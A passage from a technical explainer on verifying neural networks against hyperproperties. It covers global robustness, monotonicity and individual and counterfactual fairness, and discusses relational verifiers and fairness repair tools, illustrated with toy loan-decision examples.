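- safeNLP deals with sentences, such as users asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned all the versions into lists of numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 specifications and refuted the other 647.

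These regions come closer to what people mean by "the same", but they introduce new assumptions. The proofs about slanted digits cover only digits the generating network can produce, which may differ from how people write. The boxes in safeNLP contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type. MetaRoom's pixel ranges likewise include combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, so a proof covers more images than necessary and a counterexample still has to be checked against what a camera can see.

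## Hyperproperties that compare outputs on several inputs

A bank has to prove local robustness separately for each applicant. A requirement such as "similar applicants always receive the same decision" would cover everyone, but it compares two outputs, neither of which is known in advance. Such requirements are hyperproperties, a concept from computer security.

### From program runs to input-output pairs

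*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a program by the set of its possible runs, called traces. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because one can judge each run on its own. Many security policies are not trace properties. Noninterference, for example, requires that the commands of users with secret clearance have no effect on what other users observe. A run with secret commands is acceptable only if the program also has a run without them that looks the same to the other users. To cover such policies, the paper defines a hyperproperty as a set of permitted sets of runs. A program satisfies it if its whole set of runs is one of those sets.

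For a classifier, an input-output pair (x, C(x)) takes the place of a run. The classifier is the set of all its pairs, so a hyperproperty is a collection of permitted classifiers. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to neural networks in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Their traces also record the values in every layer, but the input determines these values, so "for all traces" still means "for all inputs".

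If two classifiers satisfy a trace property, so does any mixture that copies one of them on some inputs and the other on the rest, since every input-output pair in the mixture was already permitted. The requirement that an applicant's gender never changes the decision fails this test, so it is not a trace property. A classifier that accepts everyone satisfies the requirement, as does one that rejects everyone, but a mixture of the two that accepts men and rejects women does not.

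A k-safety property is a hyperproperty whose every violation shows up in at most k runs and remains when further runs are added. For classifiers, this means that whenever C violates the requirement, it has k or fewer input-output pairs such that every classifier with those pairs also violates it. The requirement about gender is 2-safety because accepting a man and rejecting an otherwise identical woman is enough to violate it. When k = 1, the property is an ordinary specification about one input. "No single small change to the pixels makes the classifier misread all five of these images" is a 5-safety property.

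Some hyperproperties are not k-safety for any k. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a one-second limit on a system's mean response time over all runs. Enough fast runs would bring the mean back down, however many slow ones someone collects.

### Robustness at every input

In the formula for local robustness, x0 is fixed. One can run the classifier on it once and write the answer into the formula as a constant, which leaves a statement such as "the network accepts every x in this box". That concerns one input at a time. If x0 becomes a variable, there is no constant to write in:

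∀x, x′: |x − x′| ≤ ε ⇒ C(x) = C(x′)

This is global robustness. A violation consists of two pairs, so it is a 2-safety property.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, explain that engineers want such a guarantee because a self-driving car meets inputs that nobody can list beforehand, and local verification is too slow to run on each one as it arrives. Showing that the car will not collide within the next three seconds also requires a guarantee about inputs that do not exist yet.

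Hardly any useful classifier satisfies the formula. Suppose C accepts a and rejects b, and a sequence of inputs leads from a to b in steps no longer than ε. The formula requires both ends of each step to have the same class, so a and b must have the same class, which contradicts the assumption. In a connected input space, such as the square of SMALL NETWORK's applicants, such a sequence exists for every positive ε, so only constant classifiers are globally robust there. SMALL NETWORK accepts (0.8, 0.6) and rejects (0.8, 0.6 − ε) for every positive ε, so it violates the formula however small ε is.

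The argument also applies to input spaces that are not connected, as long as steps no larger than ε lead from any input to any other. Digital images, for example, have discrete brightness levels, but steps of 1/255 lead from any image to any other. For LOAN RULE under the L1 distance, the formula with ε = 1 compares applicants who differ in one feature, and again only a constant rule satisfies it. Below ε = 1, no two different applicants are close enough to compare, so every rule satisfies the formula.

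According to Athavale and colleagues, two earlier verifiers allowed the class to change only when a categorical feature, such as type of housing, changed. This restriction rules out any decision that depends on a continuous feature, such as income, so it is of little use for robustness.

### Three repairs

The usual repairs still compare close inputs but impose a weaker requirement. Each condition in this table must hold for all x and x′ at distance at most ε.

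| Repair | Condition on x and x′ |
|---|---|
| Bounded score difference | f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ |
| Confidence threshold | C(x) = C(x′) if the confidence at x is above κ |
| Abstention | C(x) = C(x′), or the classifier abstains on x or on x′ |

**Bounded score difference.** The walk from a to b does not rule out this version, called (ε, δ)-global robustness. Each step may change the score by up to δ, so n steps may change it by up to nδ, which is enough to get from acceptance to rejection. The score of SMALL NETWORK changes by at most twice the L∞ distance between inputs, so for ε = 0.05 the smallest δ for which the formula holds is 0.1.

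The formula does not guarantee that the decision stays the same. With δ = 0.1, applicants who score at least 0.3 or below 0.1 cannot change class, but those in between might. With several classes, the winning score may fall by δ while a rival's rises by δ, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 2δ to be sure of staying ahead. The same δ must also hold across the whole input space, so a single region where the score changes steeply can make the formula false, even if no real applicant comes near that region.

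**Confidence threshold.** Athavale and colleagues start from the idea that a good network should be unsure of itself near a boundary. They therefore require stability only where it is sure. Confidence here means the largest probability that the network assigns to any class. It comes from softmax, a function that turns scores s1, …, sn into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(si) / (e^(s1) + … + e^(sn))

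SMALL NETWORK has only one score, but we can define a confidence by treating z as the score for "accept" and the constant 0.2 as the score for "reject". At ε = 0.05, the decision is stable wherever z is more than 0.1 away from the threshold, which means a confidence above 0.525. So the formula holds with κ = 0.525.

The network's confidence in this example never exceeds 0.77 in the square, so with κ = 0.8 the formula holds for every ε only because it applies to no applicant. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes no decisions, but κ must then be at least 0.73 for the formula to hold. A bank using κ = 0.6 would therefore find the original network robust and the rescaled one not robust, although both treat every applicant identically.

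Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence pass trivially. They reply that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right, and that fixing this is a separate field of research. That seems fair, but it leaves a value of κ with little meaning until someone has checked the network's calibration.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Leino, Wang and Fredrikson add an extra class, ⊥, which the classifier outputs when it abstains. It must output ⊥ throughout a strip at least ε wide between any two regions that it assigns to different ordinary classes.

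They also show how to build such a classifier from an ordinary network. Suppose score i changes by at most Ki times the distance moved, and class j has the highest score at x. Abstaining receives the score

max over i ≠ j of: si + (Ki + Kj)·r

This is the strongest rival's score if it rose as fast as possible over distance r, plus the most that class j's score could fall over the same distance. If class j still scores higher, no change of size r can alter the class, and the network gives its answer. Setting r = ε/2 makes the classifier globally robust at ε. If two inputs at distance ε received different answers, the point halfway between them would lie within ε/2 of both and would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible.

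For SMALL NETWORK at ε = 0.1, r is 0.05 and the score can change by up to 0.1 within that distance. The new classifier accepts scores of 0.3 or more, rejects scores below 0.1 and abstains in between. It still accepts the applicant (0.8, 0.7), whose score is 0.4, but abstains on (0.8, 0.61), whose score is 0.22. If applicants were spread evenly over the square, the classifier would abstain on 12% of them.

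A classifier that always abstains satisfies the formula, so satisfying it means little without a measure of accuracy. Leino and colleagues address this in training, where every abstention counts as a mistake because ⊥ is never the correct label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network classified 63% of the images correctly with a guarantee at a radius of 1.58 in Euclidean distance. The guarantee adds almost no computation per image, because the constants Ki are the same for every input and are computed only once.

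They also prove that if a network is robust at radius r around each of two inputs with different classes, the inputs must lie more than 2r apart. If a bank's records contain a good credit risk and a bad one closer together than that, no training can make the network classify both correctly and robustly at radius r. Of the three repairs, this is the only one that protects every decision the classifier makes, but someone else has to decide the cases it leaves open.

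### Monotonicity

Some requirements compare inputs that may be far apart. The demand that higher income should never hurt an applicant is called monotonicity, and it comes in two versions:

∀x, x′: x1 ≤ x1′ ∧ x2 = x2′ ⇒ (C(x) = accept ⇒ C(x′) = accept)
∀x, x′: x1 ≤ x1′ ∧ x2 = x2′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Both are 2-safety properties. Unlike global robustness, neither has a problem at decision boundaries, since a classifier may assign a different class as income rises, provided the change is in the right direction.

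SMALL NETWORK satisfies the version about decisions but violates the one about scores. For example, its score falls from 0 at (0.3, 0.3) to −0.3 at (0.6, 0.3).

Whether the network counts as monotone depends on how the bank uses the score. If the bank only compares the score with 0.2, the fall is harmless, because both applicants are far below the threshold. But if it lowers the threshold to 0 to lend more, it accepts the applicant (0.3, 0.3) and would reject the same person with twice the income. For SMALL NETWORK, decisions stay monotone at any threshold above 0. A monotone score guarantees monotone decisions at every threshold, whereas the weaker formula covers only the threshold in use. A bank that ranks applicants by score, or uses it to set interest rates, needs the stronger formula.

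### Two copies in one query

Tools for local robustness take a formula about one input. To check a 2-safety property with them, one combines two copies of the network into a product network that takes the pair (x, x′) as a single input. The copies have the same weights but separate variables. A statement about two runs of the original network is then a statement about one run of the product. Clarkson and Schneider prove that for every k-safety property of a system, there is an ordinary safety property that the k-fold product satisfies exactly when the system satisfies the k-safety property. Their theorem generalises earlier methods for showing that programs do not leak secrets.

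For the monotonicity of SMALL NETWORK's decisions, the query is whether some pair satisfies

x1 ≤ x1′, x2 = x2′, z ≥ 0.2, z′ < 0.2

together with the equations that define z and z′. It is unsatisfiable, so the property holds. For monotonicity of the score, z′ < z replaces the last two conditions, and a solver can return the pair (0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3).

The construction is easy, but the resulting problem is much harder than a local one. Doubling the number of ReLUs squares the number of combinations of cases, from 4 to 16 for SMALL NETWORK and from 2^300 to 2^600 for an ACAS Xu network. The inputs also range over the whole input space instead of a small box, so bounds rarely determine whether a ReLU is active.

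An even greater difficulty is that bounding each copy separately discards the information that the two inputs are close. For (ε, δ)-global robustness of SMALL NETWORK at ε = 0.05, the scores differ by at most 0.1. Across the square, z and z′ each lie between −1 and 1. These ranges are exact, but they imply only that z − z′ lies between −2 and 2.

The remedy is to follow the differences through the network. Write Δ for the value in one copy minus the value in the other, and t1 and t2 for the inputs to the two ReLUs. Then:

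- Δx1 and Δx2 lie between −0.05 and 0.05.
- Δt1 = Δx1 + Δx2 and Δt2 = Δx1 − Δx2 lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
- ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so Δh1 and Δh2 also lie between −0.1 and 0.1.
- Δz = Δh1 − Δh2 therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

This is still twice the true value, but ten times better than before. Wang and colleagues tighten it further by enclosing the relation between Δt and Δh between two straight lines, much as verifiers do for a single ReLU. With Δt between −0.1 and 0.1, the lines are

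(Δt − 0.1)/2 ≤ Δh ≤ (Δt + 0.1)/2

Substituting them for both ReLUs gives Δz ≤ 0.1 + Δx2, which is at most 0.15.

A solver can remove the remaining error by splitting on the sign of a difference. If Δt is positive, Δh lies between 0 and Δt, and if Δt is negative, Δh lies between Δt and 0. For example, if Δt1 ≥ 0 and Δt2 ≤ 0, then Δz is at most Δt1 − Δt2 = 2·Δx2, which is at most 0.1. In the other three combinations of signs, Δz is also at most 0.1.

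| Method | Bound on the score difference |
|---|---|
| Each copy separately | 2 |
| Ranges for the differences | 0.2 |
| Lines for the differences | 0.15 |
| Lines and splitting on both signs | 0.1 (exact) |

### Relational verifiers from 2022 to 2026

Wang and colleagues were among the first to use this. Their encoding links the two copies at every neuron, while earlier encodings linked them only at the inputs and outputs. In their example, a network with two hidden neurons, the outputs differ by at most 0.2. Bounding the copies separately gave a bound of 1.5, and tracking the differences gave 0.3 or 0.275, depending on the method. To handle larger networks, they cut the network into short stretches of layers and passed the bounds from one stretch to the next. They certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons within 5 hours, whereas the exact methods could not finish one with more than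 64 neurons in a day. In exchange for this speed, the bound may be too loose to prove a property that holds.

Athavale and colleagues built a plain product network in the verifier Marabou, with the confidence threshold as an extra condition. Marabou could not handle softmax, which contains exponentials. They therefore replaced it with an approximation made of maxima and 35 straight segments. With two classes the approximation is almost exact. With n classes the error in the confidence can reach

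(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

which is 0.17 for three classes and 0.33 for five. To certify a threshold of 0.9 with three classes, one has to prove the property at 0.73. For ten classes the error would be 0.5, and because the soundness proof also requires an approximate confidence above one half, no threshold below 1 would remain. Athavale and colleagues accordingly limit the method to between two and five classes.

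They tested it on networks of up to 50 neurons, which they trained on four datasets about people. On German Credit, which divides 1,000 bank customers into good and bad risks, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. Above 0.75 it proved robustness, even for large distances between the inputs. The other three networks were robust at all thresholds above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

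That result is weaker than it looks, at least for the two networks with only two classes. The larger of two probabilities is never below one half, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. If the proofs hold all the way down to 0.5, these networks satisfy practically the unrepaired formula. The walk from a to b then applies to them, and changing a continuous feature would hardly ever change their output. The German Credit network is the more convincing demonstration because it has counterexamples.

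The most recent advance is SABRE, a tool that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. SABRE starts with bounds from an earlier verifier, RaVeN, on the differences between two copies of the network. If these bounds don't prove the property, the calculation yields a possible counterexample, which SABRE checks by running it through the network. If the counterexample isn't real, SABRE starts branch and bound. At each step it picks one neuron, splits the problem by the sign of the difference between that neuron's values in the two copies, and bounds both halves with linear programming.

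One could also split the product network on single ReLUs, as verifiers do for local robustness, but knowing that a ReLU is active in one copy reveals little about how far apart the copies are. For SMALL NETWORK, splitting on the differences needed four cases, while splitting on the four ReLUs of the product could take sixteen. However, splitting on the differences leaves SABRE incomplete, because after it has fixed the sign of Δt, Δh can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δt, depending on where the two inputs are. This uncertainty about Δh does not matter in SMALL NETWORK, but in a larger network it can remain even after SABRE has split on every difference.

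Fukuda and colleagues compared the methods on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. The last two columns show how many problems each kind of splitting solved after RaVeN failed.

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Splitting on differences | Splitting on single ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 |
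| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating which split would tighten the final bound most. When it chose at random instead, the number of additional problems it solved fell from 204 to 116.

CIFAR-10 is the exception. When the two images could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel, splitting on single ReLUs solved 16 problems and splitting on differences solved 5. At 3/256, they solved 4 and 8 respectively. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the large number of undecided ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network. When the inputs are very close, the differences are already small, so each split on a difference gains little. They suggest combining the two kinds of splitting but have not yet worked out when to switch.

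Even with SABRE, RaVeN's successes and those SABRE adds total only 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. For the image networks, the "global" property covers only a tiny part of the input space, because both of the variable inputs it compares had to lie in a box around one chosen image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256 per pixel. By contrast, the bounds that Wang and colleagues compute hold for all pairs of close inputs in the entire input space.

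### Training networks that satisfy the formula

Instead of checking a finished network, one can build the property in. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, do this for requirements of the form

∀x, x′: (limits on x − x′) ⇒ (limits on f(x) − f(x′))

For global robustness, every feature has the same small limit in both directions. For monotonicity in income, only income may change, and only upward, and the score may not fall.

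A SMiLE network contains a large network of any design, which computes intermediate values, and two much smaller models, which compute a lower and an upper limit for each of these values. If a value lies outside its limits, the SMiLE network moves it to the nearer limit. A final linear step turns the results into the score. Since the values used in this step always lie within the limits, a verifier can ignore the large network and only needs to prove the property for every choice of values between the limits.

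Training alternates between ordinary learning and a search for counterexamples. When the solver finds a pair of inputs that could violate the property, the training procedure adds a penalty for that pair and increases it until the violation disappears. A last phase adjusts the weights without using the data until the solver can prove that no counterexample is left. This phase succeeded in all the experiments that Francobaldi and colleagues report, so each finished network is proven to satisfy the property over the entire input space.

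They compared SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, a training method designed for local robustness, on deciding whether an MNIST digit is a zero. "Guaranteed" is the share of 1,000 images for which the answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any change to the image within the given distance.

| Maximum change per pixel | SMiLE accuracy | SMiLE guaranteed | CROWN-IBP accuracy | CROWN-IBP guaranteed |
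|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.80% | 97.57% | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| 0.05 | 97.87% | 94.33% | 99.70% | 99.20% |
| 0.10 | 95.87% | 90.57% | 99.60% | 99.00% |

CROWN-IBP is more accurate throughout, but SMiLE is faster. SMiLE uses one limit on the score change that holds for every input, so any score further than that from the threshold is known to be safe without further calculation. SMiLE classified and certified the test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP, which has to compute new bounds for every image, took 11.20 seconds.

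This task makes both methods look better than they are, because about nine in ten digits are not zeros. A classifier that always answers "not a zero" would be right about 90% of the time and perfectly robust. SMiLE's 90.57% at the largest distance is only slightly above that 90%.

The shortcut that makes SMiLE easy to verify can also be too strict. The search for counterexamples may choose the same input twice and give it a different score between the limits each time. If the property allows the score to change by δ, the limits at each input can therefore be no more than δ apart. Monotonicity allows no fall at all, so by this reasoning the limits must be equal and the small models alone determine the score. Francobaldi and colleagues did obtain monotone networks for nine simple functions of one variable, most of which rise and fall. It is doubtful that the large network can contribute anything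 to a monotone score.

### Requirements with "there exists"

All the formulas so far begin with "for all" and nothing else. Now suppose a regulator demands that every rejected applicant have some feasible way to gain acceptance:

∀x ∃x′: C(x) = reject ⇒ (x′ is feasible for x ∧ C(x′) = accept)

This is also a hyperproperty relating two inputs, but a product network is not enough to decide whether it holds. To refute the formula, a solver must find a rejected x for which every feasible x′ is also rejected. The standard query only checks whether some pair (x, x′) exists. It can find a rejected applicant with one feasible change that fails, but another change may succeed for that applicant. It can also find an applicant with a change that works, but this does not show that the other applicants have one.

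Adding more copies does not help when there are infinitely many possible changes. A classifier could reject any finite set of changes for one applicant and still accept another feasible change. No finite number of pairs can therefore show a violation, so the requirement is not k-safety for any k. Clarkson and Schneider reach the same conclusion for a security policy with this pattern of quantifiers. A system that satisfies a k-safety property still satisfies it after some of its runs are removed, but removing a run that the formula requires violates the formula.

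LOAN RULE has only sixteen possible applicants, so one can check every case. It rejects ten of them. All ten can become acceptable if finding a job and buying property are both feasible, but if each applicant can do only one of the two, unemployed women without property will still be rejected.

For larger classifiers, one option is to replace "there exists" with a fixed rule for choosing the second input. Suppose applicants to SMALL NETWORK can raise income and repayment history by up to 0.3 each, to a maximum of 1. A verifier can then check whether the network would accept every rejected applicant who raised both as far as possible. This is a "for all" statement about x alone, with two copies of the network, one for x and one for the improved applicant. If it holds, so does the regulator's requirement. In general, a failure would not disprove the requirement, because a different change might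 have worked.

The failure is conclusive here because SMALL NETWORK's decision is monotone in both features, so if the largest possible improvement does not lead to acceptance, no smaller one will. The applicant (0.1, 0.1) can reach at most (0.4, 0.4), which the network rejects, so the requirement is false. It becomes true once applicants can raise each feature by 0.6, because even (0, 0) can then reach (0.6, 0.6), which the network accepts.

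## Individual fairness when only a protected attribute changes

Researchers call features such as gender and race, on which a decision should not depend, protected attributes. The simplest formula for this requirement compares inputs that agree on every other feature:

∀x, x′: (xi = xi′ for every non-protected feature i) ⇒ C(x) = C(x′)

This attribute-change formula is a 2-safety property. It avoids the problem that global robustness has at decision boundaries, because the two applicants have exactly the same income, employment and other unprotected attributes.

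LOAN RULE accepts exactly when employed ∧ (male ∨ owner). If gender is protected, the formula compares the sixteen possible applicants in eight pairs that differ only in gender. Gender makes no difference to the unemployed, whom the rule always rejects, or to employed owners, whom it always accepts. The other four applicants are employed and own no property, and they vary in gender and in whether they live in the center. All four change class when gender flips, so they form two violating pairs, one of which is Alice and her male counterpart.

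An auditor may also want to know how widespread the problem is. Gender makes no difference for 12 of the 16 possible inputs, or 75%, but the bank's applicants may not be spread evenly across the 16 inputs. If most applicants have jobs but no property, gender decides most applications.

### Three notions that papers often merge

Papers use the terms "individual fairness" and "counterfactual fairness" for this formula and for two other conditions, which a classifier may fail even if it satisfies the formula.

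Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They assume a metric d that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and a randomised classifier M, which gives each person a probability of each outcome. For all people x and y, they require

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between probability distributions. If the only outcomes are "accept" and "reject", one of their choices for D is simply the difference between the two acceptance probabilities. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, but not 0.5 and 0.7.

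The randomness is essential. Without it, acceptance probabilities can only be 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must receive the same decision. If each person in a chain is less than 1 from the next, everyone in the chain must then be in the same class, as with global robustness. A randomised classifier can avoid this by raising the acceptance probability a little at each step.

The attribute-change formula is a special case of Dwork's condition. If the distance is 0 between people who differ only in protected attributes and 1 between all others, a deterministic classifier meets the condition exactly when it satisfies the formula.

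Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what would have happened to the same person if their gender had been different. Gender may have influenced other features, so those may have to change too. Answering the question takes a causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors and equations that compute each feature from its causes. For a person with attribute a and other features x, and for every other value a′ and class y, they require

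P(C(A←a) = y | x, a) = P(C(A←a′) = y | x, a)

where C(A←a′) is the decision after setting the attribute to a′ and recomputing everything it influences.

The rule "accept when employed and owner" separates these notions. It does not use gender, so it satisfies the attribute-change formula. Now suppose that parents help sons to buy property more readily than daughters. In a toy model, family wealth is low, medium or high with equal probability, whatever the child's gender. Men own property if their family's wealth is at least medium, women only if it is high. Alice has a job but no property, so the rule rejects her. The calculation for her has three steps:

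1. Infer the background factors. A woman without property comes from a family of low or medium wealth, with probability one half each.
2. Change her gender to male and leave the family's wealth alone.
3. Recompute ownership and the decision. With medium wealth, Alice as a man would own property and the rule would accept him. With low wealth, it would not.

Her probability of acceptance is 0 as a woman and one half as a man, so the rule violates Kusner's condition.

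Neither the attribute-change formula nor counterfactual fairness implies the other. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers cause more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone satisfies the attribute-change formula but overcharges this race. Suppose the preference for red is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for this race and 0 for others. A price based on X − A depends only on U, so it is counterfactually fair, but it violates the attribute-change formula because changing A while X stays fixed changes the price.

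| Notion | What someone has to supply | "Accept when employed and owner" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-change formula | a list of protected features | satisfies it |
| Dwork's condition | a similarity metric | violates it if an employed owner and an employed non-owner are less than 1 apart |
| Kusner's condition | a causal model | violates it if gender influences ownership |

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) merges the two notions. It introduces counterfactual fairness as a causal notion, then describes a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while "all other attributes remain constant". The rule in the table is fair under that second reading. A claim that a classifier is "counterfactually fair" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which features were allowed to change.

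### Objections to each notion

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the attribute-change version too permissive, because features such as zip codes can reveal ethnicity. A bank can also satisfy the formula without changing its classifier, by entering the same gender for everyone. With "male" entered for all applicants, LOAN RULE becomes "accept when employed", but any discrimination through other features remains. A violation is hard to dispute, however, because it consists of two applicants and can be shown without a metric or causal model.

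A suitable metric could handle zip codes by placing people from different neighborhoods close together, but someone has to define it. Dwork and colleagues call access to the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what "similar" should mean and points to a proposal by Ilvento that involves a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling the metric for some pairs can guarantee the condition for all pairs. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the condition compares only similar people, so it doesn't restrict how a classifier treats people who differ a lot.

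Kusner's condition requires the most assumptions. Kusner and colleagues call the equations a strong assumption, and data cannot always determine them. In the toy model, two thirds of men and one third of women own property. These rates would be the same if ownership depended not on wealth but on another hidden factor with three equally likely levels, where women own property only at the lowest level and men only at the upper two. Alice, who owns no property, would then have to be at one of the upper levels, so as a man she would certainly own property. Her counterfactual probability of acceptance would rise from one half to 1, although no observation of applicants could distinguish the two models. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects more generally that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes them close to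 the actual one.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness gains little over requiring equal acceptance rates, because counterfactually fair algorithms already have equal rates and algorithms with equal rates need only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) replies that this argument rests on misunderstandings. Counterfactual fairness does imply equal rates if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, but equal rates alone do not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose half of all women and half of all men have some hidden trait, and a bank accepts women with the trait and men without it. The acceptance rates are equal, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision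 had only their gender been different.

### Finding violations and proving that there are none

Most tools check the attribute-change formula. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) presented the first SMT-based tool for checking it on already trained networks. The query uses two copies of the network, as in a product network, whose inputs differ only in protected features and whose output classes differ. Fairify divides the input space into boxes and computes interval bounds to find ReLUs that are inactive throughout a box. It removes these and passes the smaller network to the solver Z3. If Z3 has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that were inactive in simulations. Any proof then applies only to the reduced network, which the developer would have to use in place of the original.

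Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on three datasets: Bank Marketing (whether a client will open a term deposit), German Credit (whether a borrower is a good risk) and Adult Census (whether a person earns over $50,000). Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19 and could not decide the other six. Z3 alone decided only one network, even with 30 hours for each. Results for individual boxes can still help a developer locate the problem. In a German Credit network with 24 neurons, Fairify proved 199 of 201 boxes fair and found violations in the other two.

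*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) turns such partial results into a guaranteed percentage. Its example is a hiring network with 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs of a man and a woman with the same interview score and experience. Bounds for all applicants together prove nothing, so FairQuant splits the applicants by score. It can then certify fairness for the 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5 and the six with a score of 3, which together are 60% of the pairs. Kim and colleagues also tested the verifier α,β-CROWN on a network that merged two copies of the original. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness.

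In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) run a network on a concrete input, record which ReLUs are active, and use a solver to look for an input that produces a different combination. Their earlier tool, PyCT, does this for one given person at a time, changing only the protected attribute. The new tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network that share the non-protected features. If PyFair exhausts all combinations without finding a violation, the formula holds.

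| Test | Networks | Violation found | Proved fair | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify | 25 | 19 | 0 | 6 |
| PyCT, same networks | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| PyFair, several protected attributes | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| PyFair, networks made fair on purpose | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

PyCT found violations in five networks where Fairify had not, and missed one that Fairify had found. PyCT also had more time, with reported runs of up to 17 hours, but it found three of the five extra violations in less than 30 minutes.

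The last row shows how hard it is to prove fairness. Huang and colleagues made these five German Credit networks fair by setting every weight on the age input to zero, so the weights alone show that age has no effect. PyFair still ran out of time on three of them. It proved fairness only for the two smallest, with 23 and 24 neurons, and one of those proofs took 1,798 of the 1,800 seconds allowed. Vidal and Ferry list fairness auditing as NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

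Sampling cannot prove that a network is fair. For four of the Bank Marketing networks, Huang and colleagues changed the age of randomly chosen clients and saw no change in the decisions, but both PyCT and Fairify found violations. Retraining an Adult Census network with two existing methods reduced the sampled violation rate from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a violation in every retrained version.

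Given the metric, a linear program can compute the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet Dwork's condition. Fairify checks deterministic networks against a simpler version of the condition, which also allows non-protected features to differ slightly, for example age by up to five years. If this version holds over the whole input space, age cannot affect the decision at all, because a chain of small steps connects any two ages.

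### Training and repair

Trained networks are hard to prove fair, so Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with an untrained network that is easy to prove fair and try to keep it fair during training. They used six datasets and networks with 124 hidden neurons. The initial weights were close to zero, so the inputs had little effect on the output, and Fairify proved all six starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes. The longest proof covered all 16,000 boxes for Adult Census. On an already trained network for the same task, Fairify spent 178 minutes on 21 boxes, found violations in 15 and could not decide the other six.

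During training, the algorithm randomly replaces some people's protected attributes with other values. Zhang and Sun choose the replacement probability so that, on average, the updates do not favor any value. On the test data, changing the protected attribute never altered the trained networks' decisions, whereas with ordinary training it altered 3% to 74% of decisions, depending on the dataset and attribute. Accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training except on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, where it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

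Zhang and Sun conclude that the trained networks need no further verification, but their proof shows only that an update preserves fairness in expectation. Suppose the weight on gender starts at zero and each update raises or lowers it by 0.01 with equal probability. The expected change is zero, but the weight is no longer zero after the first update. That weight alone can make the decision depend on gender for an applicant near the threshold. The test results are good evidence about people like those in the data, but they do not prove that the formula holds for every input.

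*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower but sound guarantee. Its tool, ProF, takes a trained network and 100 people from the training data. It adjusts the earlier layers so that people who differ only in protected attributes produce similar values there. For each of the 100 people, it then bounds the network's outputs for everyone similar to that person. Finally, it uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each set of outputs entirely on one side of the threshold.

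They repaired networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies on four datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. These are the average shares of people for whom a violation existed:

| Checked on | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 people used for repair | 9.22% | 0% |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% |

Only the first row comes with a guarantee. The repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. Its weakest result on a full dataset was for race in Adult Census, where violations remained for 1.48% of records, or about 720 people.

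Entering the same value of the protected attribute for everyone would remove all these violations, and proving this needs no solver. Neither paper includes this remedy as a baseline, so the results do not show whether training or repair preserves more accuracy than it does. The remedy is not enough when other features may also differ slightly. ProF handles that case too, but its guarantee again holds only around the 100 people.

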